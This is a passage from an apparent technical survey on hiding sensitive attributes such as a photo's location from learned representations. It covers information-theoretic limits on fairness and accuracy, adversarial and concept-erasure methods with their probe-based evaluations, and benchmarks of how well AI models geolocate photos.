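Wick and colleagues observed the same overcorrection. They made positive examples from one group rarer in the training data but not in the test data. The ordinary classifier learned the false correlation and selected too few people from that group. Two methods that enforced fairness on the training data selected too many, and accuracy suffered in both cases. Their own method also measured selection rates on unlabelled data that did not contain the correlation. It kept the rates almost equal and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. *How to be fair?* (2024) stresses that it was the only fair method in the experiment to withstand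 the change.

Nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a correlation will last. If it does, removing the country from the blurred photos lowers accuracy by 20 points with no benefit. Removal can also fail when the target becomes more or less common. In domain adaptation, A can indicate whether a photo comes from the training set or the new data, and the error floor then applies to the sum of the error rates on the two sets. If 80% of training photos and 20% of new photos show tiled roofs, a classifier that answers "tiled" equally often on both has error rates that add up to at least 0.6.

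### Asking for independence given the target

An owner can avoid the error floor by requiring equalized odds instead of demographic parity. Equalized odds, which Zhao and Gordon attribute to Hardt and colleagues, requires the prediction to be independent of A among cases with the same target. A classifier must recognise the same share of tiled roofs in both countries, and mistake the same share of untiled roofs for tiled ones. A perfect predictor meets this requirement, but it violates demographic parity whenever the base rates differ.

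The corresponding requirement for a representation is I(A;Z|Y) = 0, so that someone who already knows the target learns nothing more about the attribute from Z. By the chain rule,

I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;Y) + I(A;Z|Y) = I(A;Y).

The leak is therefore at most I(A;Y), and it equals I(A;Y) if Z determines the target Y. In the roof example, the owner keeps 100% accuracy and accepts a leak of 0.278 bits.

Exact removal and equalized odds do not imply each other. The three-valued roof representation, with its "ambiguous" label, satisfies exact removal, but it gives 0.322 bits about the country to someone who already knows the roof. The plain roof label gives that person no further information, but it leaks 0.278 bits about the country to everyone else. Equalized odds therefore suits a lender who may treat groups differently to the extent that their repayment differs. It suits someone keeping a location secret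 less well, because an observer can use whatever the target reveals about the location.

When two groups have different base rates, a yes/no classifier can satisfy both parity and equalized odds only if its predictions are unrelated to the target. Under equalized odds, it predicts "yes" for the same share t of the true "yes" cases in both groups, and for the same share f of the true "no" cases. A group with base rate b then gets a "yes" at the rate f + (t − f)·b. Parity requires this rate to be equal in both groups. Because the base rates differ, t must equal f. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when both can hold.

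Equalized odds can also reduce accuracy when no perfect predictor is available. In the exam example, equalising even one kind of mistake made the classifier less accurate for group 0. Zhao and Gordon also cite Chouldechova's theorem that, when base rates differ, an imperfect yes/no classifier cannot both satisfy equalized odds and give "yes" and "no" answers that are equally reliable in both groups. Equalized odds also takes the labels as given, so in the hiring example, a classifier that reproduced the managers' records exactly would satisfy it while selecting 60% of one group and 20% of the other.

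### Does removal make error rates more equal?

Zhao and Gordon also prove a positive result about accuracy parity, which means that both groups have the same error rate. For a classifier on a representation Z,

|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + d + m.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the error rates of each group's best rule on Z, and they measure the noise. The term d is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, and m is how often the two groups' best rules disagree, measured in the group where they disagree less.

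We can prove this by comparing the classifier with each group's best rule. In group 0, the classifier's error rate differs from its disagreement rate with that group's best rule by at most n₀, and the same holds in group 1 with n₁. The two disagreement rates differ by at most m + d, because replacing one group's rule with the other's changes the rate by at most m, and measuring the rate in the other group changes it by at most d.

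Exact removal makes d zero. If the same rule is best for both groups and there is little noise, a classifier's error rates for the two groups must then be close. But removal can make the best rule differ between groups. With the three-valued roof representation, the best answer for "ambiguous" is "tiled" in Country 1 and "untiled" in Country 0. Here n₀ and n₁ are both zero, and m is 0.6. A classifier that always answers "tiled" for ambiguous photos has an error rate of 0% in Country 1 and 60% in Country 0, the largest difference the theorem allows. Hiding the country creates this inequality, because a perfect classifier using the original photos makes no errors in either country.

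Zhao and Gordon's census experiment gives the positive result little support. Without an adversary, the error rates for men and women differed by 0.115. As the adversarial weight rose, the difference went to 0.116, then 0.106 at two successive settings, and then 0.112. They call this a gradual decrease and attribute its slowness to noise and to differences between the groups' best rules. But at the strongest setting, the difference was almost as large as without an adversary, and both the overall error and the joint error had increased.

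### When the current model can still improve

Accuracy and fairness can also improve together when a model is below the frontier. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied US property tax assessments using 26 million house sales from 2018 to 2023. Assessors tend to overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap houses pay too much tax relative to their houses' value. The paper defines fairer assessments as those with less of this bias.

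One experiment compared a model that used three property characteristics with one that used all available characteristics. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. Another experiment added neighbourhood census data to models based on the existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of these.

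This is strong evidence that better data can improve both accuracy and fairness, but the models became fairer by using more information, not by hiding any. A perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair by this measure, but a more accurate one is not necessarily fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct real errors and still shift the tax burden towards cheaper houses. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for assessors who are already close to the frontier.

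Adding a feature can also move the frontier itself. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes a group's "yes" and "no" cases easier to separate if and only if it carries information about Y that X does not. In the exam example, they add a second test on which qualified candidates in group 0 average 2 and unqualified ones average 1. This lowers the group's best error rate from 6.7% to about 5.7%.

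A model trained on limited data has some room to improve even without new features. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study a single linear model that serves two groups, where fairness means similar prediction errors for both. A model estimated from a finite sample generally misses the point on the fairness-accuracy frontier its designer aimed for. The shortfall shrinks as the samples grow, but it can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. They recommend collecting similar amounts of data from both groups when the relationship between inputs and target differs greatly between the groups and the distribution of the inputs is not known in advance.

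On standard benchmarks, researchers still find that strict fairness requirements reduce accuracy. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tests several definitions of fairness on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data and on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. Accuracy stayed fairly stable while the weight on fairness was small and fell visibly as the weight increased. The size of the loss depended on the dataset and on how far a model trained for accuracy alone was from meeting the chosen definition. Menon and Williamson's convex frontier would produce this pattern for demographic parity.

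## How close do existing removal methods come to the limits?

Removing an attribute can lower accuracy because the attribute is related to the target, or because the method removes more information than it has to. The limits help separate these two causes. If a method lowers accuracy by ten points and the limits require a loss of only two, a better method might recover the other eight.

### Training against an adversary

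Many methods train an encoder g to defeat an adversary, a network that tries to predict A from Z, while a classifier h predicts the target from the same Z. Zhao, Tian and colleagues write the objective as

min over g and h, max over the adversary: L(Y) − λ·L(A),

where L(Y) is the classifier's log-loss, L(A) is the adversary's log-loss and λ is the weight on hiding the attribute. Training adjusts the adversary to make L(A) small and the encoder to make it large. The L(Y) term stops the encoder from sending every input to the same constant. Some versions update the networks in turn. Others put a gradient reversal layer between encoder and adversary. This layer flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder, so one update trains both in opposite directions.

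With unlimited networks and perfect training, the two losses become H(Y|Z) and H(A|Z), and the encoder in effect maximises I(Y;Z) − λ·I(A;Z). For the roofs, if λ is 1 or less, the best encoder releases the correct roof label and leaks 0.278 bits about the country. A larger λ hides more, but no value of λ makes exact removal the best choice, because the frontier is flat where leakage is zero. At λ = 5, for example, marking 53% of the photos ambiguous instead of 60% raises the objective, because it adds 0.07 bits about the roof and leaks only 0.0075 bits about the country. For a larger λ, a smaller step in the same direction still raises the objective.

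Zhao, Tian and colleagues first state the problem using error rates instead of log-losses, so the encoder minimises the classifier's error plus λ times the adversary's advantage. In the roof example, every extra 0.1 of advantage allows five more points of accuracy, so exact removal is best when λ is above 0.5, and the correct roof label is best when λ is below 0.5. Nobody can train a network on this version directly, because error rates are intractable to minimise.

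Their early experiments compared nine methods on two datasets. On the Adult census data, the networks predicted income while hiding gender, age (over 35 or not) or education (whether the person had entered college). The table shows the results for the version that updates the networks in turn, averaged over ten runs. "Constant guess" is the accuracy of always naming the larger group. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the highest income accuracy that exact removal would allow if the inputs determined income. It equals 1 minus the product of Δ and the smaller group's share, because the way to reach parity with the fewest errors puts them all in the smaller group.

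| Hidden attribute | Adversary, λ = 0 | Adversary, λ = 5 | Constant guess | Income, λ = 0 | Income, λ = 5 | Ceiling for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.1% | 67.4% | 67.5% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 93.5% |
| Age | 71.9% | 55.7% | 54.6% | 84.7% | 84.5% | 89.4% |
| Education | 70.9% | 54.6% | 54.6% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 92.4% |

Hiding the attribute lowered accuracy by less than half a point in every case. The ceilings did not make this loss necessary, since they are well above the network's accuracy with nothing hidden.

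The adversary's 67.4% accuracy on gender is weaker evidence of removal than it appears. Men make up 85% of the high earners in this data and 62% of the low earners, so an observer who knew everyone's true income would still guess "man" every time and be right 67.5% of the time. The adversary's accuracy could therefore be this low even if the representation leaked as much about gender as income itself does, and the adversarial network in the earlier information-plane comparison leaked more than that. The results for age and education are better evidence. An observer who knew only true income would guess age correctly 59.2% of the time and education 60.6% of the time, and the trained adversaries were less accurate on both.

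A third adversarial method, which rewards the encoder for making the adversary maximally uncertain, was unstable. When it was used to hide gender at λ = 5, income accuracy fell to 78.9%, and the adversary's accuracy averaged 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. Always guessing the same gender gets 67.5%, so an adversary at 57.0% has trained badly, and its low accuracy doesn't show how much information about gender still leaks.

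Two of the other methods achieved differential privacy by adding random noise to the features or to the training process. The representation lost information about both the target and the attribute when there was a lot of noise and kept both when there was little, as one would expect of noise not aimed at any particular attribute.

Even when an adversary trains well, an encoder that defeats it may not defeat a different one. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) cites Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 finding that a classifier trained after the encoder is finished may still recover the attribute.

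### Removing what a linear probe can read

Concept erasure edits the features of an already trained model. Its early methods were designed for provable protection against linear observers rather than protection against all observers. INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict A, deletes the direction in feature space that the classifier uses, and repeats until linear classifiers fail. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, achieves this in one step with a formula. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* recounts their result that linear erasure is perfect only when every group has the same average representation. LEACE equalises the averages while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance.

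If two groups have the same average features, no linear probe can predict group membership with a lower convex loss, such as log-loss, than a probe that ignores the features. A linear probe scores each item with a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, so both groups have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss in each group is at least the loss at that average score. Giving every item the average score would therefore do at least as well.

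This guarantee covers losses but not accuracy. Suppose a feature is 0 for everyone in group 0, −1 for 90% of group 1 and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so the best logistic regression gives everyone the same prediction. But if the groups are equally large, guessing "group 1" whenever the feature is below −0.5 is right 95% of the time, and that rule is also linear apart from its final threshold.

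Nonlinear probes can do better still, as with the two coins M and K in the first section. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary still separates two groups of two points each after LEACE.

### Keeping the covariance with the target

Equalising the averages can also remove features that predict the target. SPLINCE, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds the requirement that the covariance between the representation and the target stay unchanged.

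For a yes/no attribute, list the covariance of each feature with A and call the list a. Call the list of covariances with the target y. Then find weights v for which the weighted sum of the numbers in a is 1 and the weighted sum of the numbers in y is 0. Such weights exist unless the two lists are proportional to each other. The edited representation is

z = x − (v·x)·a,

where v·x is the weighted sum of the features of x. Its covariance with A is a − 1·a = 0, and its covariance with the target is y − 0·a = y. When many choices of v satisfy the conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least.

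Suppose the original representation in the roof example has two features, the roof (1 for tiled, −1 for untiled) and the country (1 or −1). Their correlation is 0.6, so the covariances with A are (0.6, 1) and those with the target are (1, 0.6). After this edit, the second feature is always 0.6 times the first, so it adds no information. The first feature equals (roof − 0.6·country)/0.64.

| Photo | Share of all photos | Released number |
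|---|---|---|
| Tiled, Country 1 | 40% | 0.625 |
| Tiled, Country 0 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Untiled, Country 1 | 10% | −2.5 |
| Untiled, Country 0 | 40% | −0.625 |

The average is 0 in both countries, so logistic regression cannot predict the country. The sign of the number still identifies every roof, which gives 100% accuracy, while exact removal allows at most 70%.

The bounds still hold, because they apply to all observers, while this representation hides the country only from linear probes scored by a convex loss. Each released number corresponds to a single combination of roof and country, so anyone with a list of the four numbers can determine the country, and the representation leaks the full 1 bit. Simply answering "Country 1" for every positive number is right 80% of the time.

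A linear regression on the released number explains 64% of the variance of the roof variable, which is the maximum (1 − ρ²) that the regression bound allows for a correlation of 0.6. Preserving the covariance does not raise the explained variance above this limit, because the edit also increases the variance of the feature from 1 to 1.56.

LEACE and SPLINCE erase the same direction in feature space, so an unregularised linear classifier retrained on either output does equally well. The covariance that SPLINCE preserves helps when the existing classifier is not retrained, or when regularisation penalises the large weights needed to recover a shrunken signal.

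### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* studies how to hide the attribute from all observers. It maximises I(X;Z) while keeping I(A;Z) below a small constant, which is the privacy funnel with the goal and constraint swapped. The analysis assumes that the input has finitely many values, more than the attribute has, and that each input value occurs in only one group. When the groups' distributions differ only by a renaming of the input values, the paper's "perfect erasure functions" are the pairings described earlier, which reach the ceiling H(X|A).

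For other distributions, the paper's method chooses a common output distribution and then maps each group's inputs onto it with as little randomness as possible. Finding the least random mapping, called the minimum entropy coupling, is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. The common distribution is either copied from one group or found by a general-purpose search, and copying often worked better.

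The paper also states that the ceiling is out of reach in this case. That is true only if g may not randomise, and the paper's own method for unequal groups does randomise. Suppose that group 1 has two equally likely inputs, while group 0 has one input with probability 75% and another with 25%. If the groups are equally large, the ceiling is 0.906 bits. Copying group 1's distribution keeps only 0.656 bits, but three outputs reach the ceiling:

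- In group 1, the first input always produces output 1, and the second produces output 2 or 3 with equal probability.
- In group 0, the common input produces output 1 two-thirds of the time and output 2 otherwise, and the rare input always produces output 3.

The outputs have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% in both groups, so they leak no information about the group. Anyone who knows the group can recover the input from the output, which is the condition for reaching the ceiling. Cutting the probabilities into small enough pieces achieves the same result for any finite distributions.

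A more serious difficulty is that the objective ignores which inputs share an output. Take 100 equally likely roof photos from each country, and let g pair each photo from Country 1 with one from Country 0 and release only the pair's label. Every pairing leaks nothing and keeps 6.64 of the 7.64 bits about which photo it is. But the pairings differ greatly in what they preserve about the roof:

| Pairing | Bits about the roof | Best accuracy |
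|---|---|---|
| Same kind of roof wherever possible | 0.40 | 70% |
| Random | about 0.32 | about 66% |
| Always opposite kinds | 0 | 50% |

The first pairing does as well as the three-valued representation, which is the best possible for this target. According to the paper, any one-to-one matching satisfies its conditions when all inputs in a group are equally likely, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the first pairing to the last.

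The paper tested its method, the perfect erasure function, on synthetic data where the ceiling is known, with 10,000 three-dimensional points from each of two groups. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information about the input but leaked group membership. FaRM and KRaM, two nonlinear methods, hid group membership well but lost most of the other information. The perfect erasure function had no measurable leak, and it reached the ceiling when the groups had equal distributions.

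On real data, the method removed gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from online comments. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model had turned each comment into a vector of 3,072 numbers, which the paper calls a GPT-4 representation. In both tests, the method leaked less about the removed attribute than its competitors did, and a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors about as well as it could after the other nonlinear methods. When a second model predicted toxicity from the edited comment vectors, its scores depended less on religion than with any competing method, and its squared error rose only slightly.

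The theoretical guarantee does not apply to these tests. It assumes that g uses the exact distribution of each group, but in the tests the method had to estimate these distributions from samples. The limit for such data is also unknown. The tests therefore rank the methods but do not measure how far any of them is from the limit.

### Obliviator and its successor

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). A kernel gives each pair of items a similarity score, and HSIC compares the scores for the representations Z with those for the attribute A. It is positive if people with similar representations share a gender more often than chance would produce. More exactly, HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of Z and functions of A. With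 a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if Z and A are independent, a property no linear measure has.

Earlier kernel methods mapped the features into a larger space and erased the attribute linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that an observer can still apply another nonlinear function to the result. Obliviator instead trains an encoder with a loss that rewards a low HSIC between the output and A. The loss also rewards a high HSIC between the output and the original input, the current round's input and, if labels are available, the target. After each round, a second step reshapes the features to make the useful information easier to find, using only functions that have no covariance with A. The procedure then repeats, and each round gives one point on a curve of task accuracy against attribute accuracy.

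The main test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, with profession (28 possibilities) as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. The representations come from language models such as BERT. Akbari and colleagues ran several nonlinear probes after each round and recorded the highest accuracy. On BERT features fine-tuned for the task, the best older method still let a probe predict gender 14 percentage points better than chance. With unmodified features and no profession labels, the gap was 8 points. Obliviator reduced probe accuracy to roughly chance in both settings.

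Simai and colleagues then showed how much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. They train an encoder to produce Z and a decoder to reconstruct the input from Z and A together. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between Z and A. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, Z need not contain it. The general bound justifies this design. When a deterministic Z is independent of A,

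I(X;Z) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A),

so the encoder keeps the most information when the decoder can reconstruct the input perfectly.

Obliviator and the newer method were compared at roughly equal gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator include versions with and without profession labels, and the newer method never uses those labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
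|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

These figures come from the developers of the competing method, and most are approximate. But a gain of 13 points or more on BERT leaves little doubt that Obliviator's curve was well short of the frontier. Much of the "cost" in its paper's title came from that particular method.

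Akbari and colleagues found that, when Obliviator could use profession labels, it lost much less accuracy on DeepSeek's features than on BERT's. They concluded that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned, and not necessarily an inherent link between profession and gender. The comparison does support the claim that the trade-off depends on what a model has learned, since the labels are the same for every model and cannot explain the difference. But it does not rule out an inherent loss. If men and women are equally numerous, an accuracy of 76% under exact removal is possible only if the total variation distance between their profession distributions is at most 0.48. Anyone with the labels can calculate that distance by counting how many men and women are in each profession.

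Another of their experiments shows the inherent part more clearly. The task was to label tweets as happy or sad while hiding race, which is inferred from dialect in this dataset. Akbari and colleagues varied the racial make-up of each class and found that the trade-off worsened as the sample became more skewed. They attribute this to error in estimating HSIC. But if the classes are equally large, Δ is 0.6 when 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African-American English, the same as for the roofs. No classifier that satisfies parity on that sample can be more than 70% accurate on it, so at least part of the decline would occur even with perfect estimates.

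The theory behind the newer method assumes that the input combines the attribute with other content that is independent of it, which excludes the correlation that makes removal destroy other information. Simai and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which the attribute depended to a varying degree, α, on one of three hidden numbers. A probe's accuracy at predicting the attribute stayed near chance at every α. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became gradually less recoverable as α grew. At α = 0.5, most of the third number's variance survived, as the limits for Gaussian data would suggest. The attribute is a coarse version of a score that has correlation α with the third number, and removing even the whole score would leave 1 − α², or 75%, of the variance.

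### Estimated frontiers for vision models

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated label-space and data-space frontiers, then compared them with more than 1,000 pre-trained vision models and with representations from methods designed for fairness. Most were far from both frontiers.

Part of the gap to the label-space frontier may come from uninformative photos. Existing methods could close the gap to the data-space frontier, because a trained encoder achieved those results from the photos alone. That gap probably understates the room for improvement, since a better training method would move the estimated frontier outwards, as happened with Obliviator's curve within a year.

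One end of the label-space frontier can be calculated from the counts without training a model. Zhao, Tian and colleagues used UTKFace, a set of 23,705 face photos, with gender as the target and with age and ethnicity each coded into two groups.

| Hidden attribute | Share labelled 1 for gender, by group | Δ | Highest accuracy under exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (35 or under, over 35) | 54.4%, 36.0% | 0.184 | 93.3% |
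| Ethnicity (white, non-white) | 45.7%, 49.3% | 0.036 | 98.5% |

Hiding ethnicity in this dataset therefore need not lower accuracy by much more than a point. If a method loses substantially more, either it discards useful information or the photos don't allow the encoder to separate the two attributes. The relationship between the labels cannot explain the extra loss.

### What a failed probe can miss

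Almost every figure in this section depends on a probe, and a probe can only understate the leak. With 50 coins, the two-coin example becomes much harder for a probe. If A is 1 when the number of heads is odd, a probe that misses even one flip can't predict A better than chance, and training a network by small adjustments gives it almost no signal toward the rule. Akbari and colleagues test several kinds of probe and report the best, which reduces the risk of missing a leak but doesn't eliminate it.

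A small test set can also hide a leak. With 1,000 test photos and two equally common groups, chance alone moves a probe's measured accuracy by about 1.6 points in either direction, so a true accuracy of 51% is hard to distinguish from 50%. When the groups are unequal, accuracy can stay at the level of always guessing the larger group despite a leak, as with gender in the census data. Log-loss or the observer's advantage would reveal such a leak.

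HSIC has a different weakness, because it can shrink without any loss of information. Simai and colleagues prove that, with a fixed kernel, multiplying a representation by a small enough number brings its HSIC as close to zero as one likes, even though the scaling can be reversed. They use this to argue against rewarding a high HSIC with the input, as Obliviator does, but HSIC with the attribute shrinks in the same way. So although an HSIC of exactly zero proves independence, a small one may only mean that the features have been scaled down. In their simulation, they guard against this by rescaling the kernel to fit each batch of data.

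Measuring the leak in bits would avoid these problems, but no one can do it reliably. The obvious method, counting how often each value of Z occurs with each value of A, overstates the leak in high dimensions. No two photos have the same features, so each value of Z occurs once, with one country. The estimated leak is then a full bit, as if Z determined the country, even if the features are pure noise.

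The information about the whole input is even harder to measure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* cites a proof by McAllester and Stratos that no method that works for every distribution can certify more than roughly log n bits of mutual information from n samples. With a million samples, a method can certify at most about 20 bits, while the features of a photo may carry thousands. The paper therefore reports reconstruction error for its real datasets and gives information in bits only for the synthetic ones.

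Simai and colleagues also use a permutation test, which does not need an estimate in bits. The test shuffles the attribute labels many times and recalculates HSIC after each shuffle. If the value for the true labels is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, Z still depends on A. Otherwise, the dependence may be absent or too weak for that kernel to detect in a sample of that size.

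## Which image tasks depend on location, and what do the limits say about them?

For a photo, the sensitive attribute A can be the place where someone took it. The harm from removing A depends mainly on how much a task's answers vary by place, so the same removal can ruin one task without affecting another. It also depends on how precisely A specifies the place, such as by country, city or street address. Some of the exact limits assume that the photo determines A, and geolocation benchmarks can partly test this assumption.

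### How well do current models locate a photo?

Street scenes from large cities come close to determining A at the scale of countries. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,207 panoramas from near the centres of populous cities around the world. Given a single view, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 94.28% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate at short distances, placing 73.99% of the views within 25 km of the true spot but only 15.01% within 1 km.

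The choice of photos affects these figures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used street views from 88 countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 54.55% of them within 200 km of their true location, compared with 80.53% of the big-city views that Xue and colleagues collected. Within 1 km, the results were similar, at 11.11% and 11.50%.

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities, letting them turn the camera and move around before answering. The models named the right country for 52.4% to 81.2% of locations and the right city for 14.3% to 50.1%. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations from Street View, got the country right 36.6% of the time and the city 7.1% of the time.

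Newer models still trail experts. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The five models that were best at naming places got the country right 81.5% to 88.9% of the time and the street right 27.3% to 45.5% of the time. These ranges are rough because the test had only 27 country questions and 11 street questions. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world championships, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km, compared with 70 km for the better of the two finalists in each round. The model did better when it could look around but not move, scoring the equivalent of about 110 km, so a single panorama held most of the clues it could use.

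A model can score low for reasons other than lacking the information. In the two sets of coordinate tasks, 45.7% and 38.6% of attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to answer. In the second set, GPT-5.4 always answered, but GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 scored higher on average when they did answer. They may have answered only the easier cases.

Methods for locating photos have become more accurate at both city and street scale. *SpotAgent* (2026) compares methods on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of test photos. A 2017 method placed 19.4% of the photos within 25 km of their true location and 7.2% within 1 km, while the new method reaches 40.36% and 14.12%.

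### From accuracy to information

These results give a lower bound on how much a photo reveals, but no upper bound. Suppose a model names the right city for half of the photos from 100 equally common cities. Someone who sees its answer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is right. In the half of cases where it is wrong, at most log₂99, or 6.63 bits, of uncertainty about the city remain. The average uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + 6.63/2, or 4.3 bits, compared with 6.6 bits without the answer, so a photo carries at least 2.3 bits about the city on average. The true figure may be much higher, because a better observer may use clues that the model missed.

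Some photos carry almost no information about where they were taken. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) had a person and a vision model each check 429 candidate street-level images. The person rejected 65 images that the model accepted, mainly because nothing in the frame identified a location. A sharp, well-lit photo of a blank wall would pass all of the model's checks.

At very short distances, current models do poorly even on selected images. Zhang and Wang asked five models whether a photo came from within 150 m of a claimed place. They used d′, which is zero for guessing, to measure how well each model separated true claims from false ones. No model reached a d′ of 1 at the tolerance a practical check would need. With a d′ of 1, an unbiased judge would be right 69% of the time if true and false claims were equally common.

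Averages also hide large differences between photos. When Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on ordinary outdoor photos, its median error was 9.24 km, but its mean error was 520.93 km because it missed some locations by thousands of kilometers. Mukherjee and colleagues also report a severe bias between developed and developing regions. The average leak could therefore be small even if people in well-documented places are almost completely exposed.

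### When the photo does not determine the place

The floor on error rates needs no assumption about what a photo reveals, so it holds even if the photos are blurred.

The general bound on information assumes that A adds nothing about the target Y once the photo is known. This can fail for species recognition. Two kinds of bird may look identical and live on opposite sides of a mountain range, so that someone who knows the location can name a bird that the photo alone does not identify. Without the assumption, the same derivation gives, under exact removal,

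I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) − I(A;Y) + I(A;Y|X).

The last term is the information about the species that the place adds to the photo. If the two birds are equally common and stand against a plain sky, I(A;Y) and I(A;Y|X) are both 1 bit and cancel out. Removing the place from such a photo loses no information about the species, because the photo contained none.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues found an exact limit for a yes/no target, H(Y) − Δ·H(A). It requires the strongest assumption, that the photo determines both the target and the place. This is a reasonable approximation for clear street views when A is the country, but no current benchmark supports it when A is a street address.

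### Which tasks give the place away?

Any representation that lets someone answer a task correctly for every photo leaks at least I(A;Y) of information about the place, so I(A;Y) is a natural way to order tasks.

The first such task is naming a famous landmark. If the landmark stands in only one city, its name determines the city, and the leak equals H(A). Benchmark designers leave out such photos for the same reason. Mao and colleagues excluded locations from two of their tasks if the first view showed a famous landmark, because a model could recognise the landmark without exploring. Zhang and Wang avoided sites such as the Eiffel Tower, partly because they are too easy to help distinguish good models from bad ones.

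Reading signs comes next, and how much it reveals about location varies widely. A street name or phone number can identify a single address, while the language of a sign only narrows the place down to where people use that language. When Xu and colleagues replaced the Romanian words on some red shop signs with Polish ones, a model's location guess moved from Chişinău to Warsaw. Detecting only that a sign is present would reveal far less.

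Identifying species depends on location because animals and plants have limited ranges. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on data from unfamiliar sources, includes wildlife photos from automatic cameras called camera traps. It notes that the relative frequencies of animals vary drastically between cameras. It also cites evidence that poverty measures are highly correlated across space, so estimating wealth from satellite images also depends on location.

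Location can determine a task's label without the label revealing much about location. For example, someone who knows the exact coordinates can look up on a map whether the land is forest, farmland or town, so location almost determines land cover. But land cover reveals little about location, because there are many forests. The mutual information between the two cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(Y). With eight equally common types of land cover, H(Y) is 3 bits, whereas picking out one of a million equally likely places takes about 20 bits. A task with few possible answers can therefore depend completely on location and still require leaking only a little information about it.

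Classifying buildings probably belongs lower down, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues masked houses, trees and plants to edit the parts of a photo that models use most to locate it, so the appearance of buildings is an important clue to location. A coarse label such as "house" or "office block" may leave out most of that clue, while an architectural style may keep it.

Even a task like counting people can depend on location, because counts can vary from place to place. *WILDS* also includes the task of finding heads of wheat in images of fields. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely than in others, so the number of heads in an image gives some information about the region. The number of people gives similar information in a collection that contains photos of busy city squares and empty country roads. The order of tasks by how much they depend on location therefore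 varies between photo collections and has to be measured for each one.

Comparing models' performance on different tasks does not measure how much those tasks depend on location. Across 23 models, Mao and colleagues found a weak rank correlation between scores for giving coordinates and scores for finding, reading and counting objects (0.39, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.69). This correlation is between the models' skills, and a model could be good at both tasks or only one, however much the counts reveal about the place. The second task also requires more walking. Three of the four best models at giving coordinates made at most 3.1 moves per attempt on that task and 8.2 to 9.3 when looking for objects.

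### Two countries with two cities each

Suppose that photos come equally often from four cities, two in each of two countries. The location then holds 2 bits, one for the country, C, and one for the city within it, T. By the chain rule, the leak also has two parts:

I(A;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(T;Z|C).

The first part is the information Z contains about the country, and the second is the information it adds about the city once the country is known. The table gives both parts for five tasks when Z is the correct answer, the choice that leaks the least while still allowing full performance.

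| Task | Bits about the country | Further bits about the city | Smallest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a landmark unique to each city | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Name the language of a sign (one per country) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Say whether the roof is tiled (80% in one country, 20% in the other) | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Say whether there are tram tracks (80% in one city of each country, 20% in the other) | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
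| Count people (same distribution everywhere) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the owner wants to hide the city from people who already know the country, as when someone posts a holiday photo and mentions the country in the caption. This requires only that the second part of the leak be zero. The correct roof label already meets this requirement, because tiled roofs are equally common in both cities of a country, so accuracy on the roof task stays at 100%.

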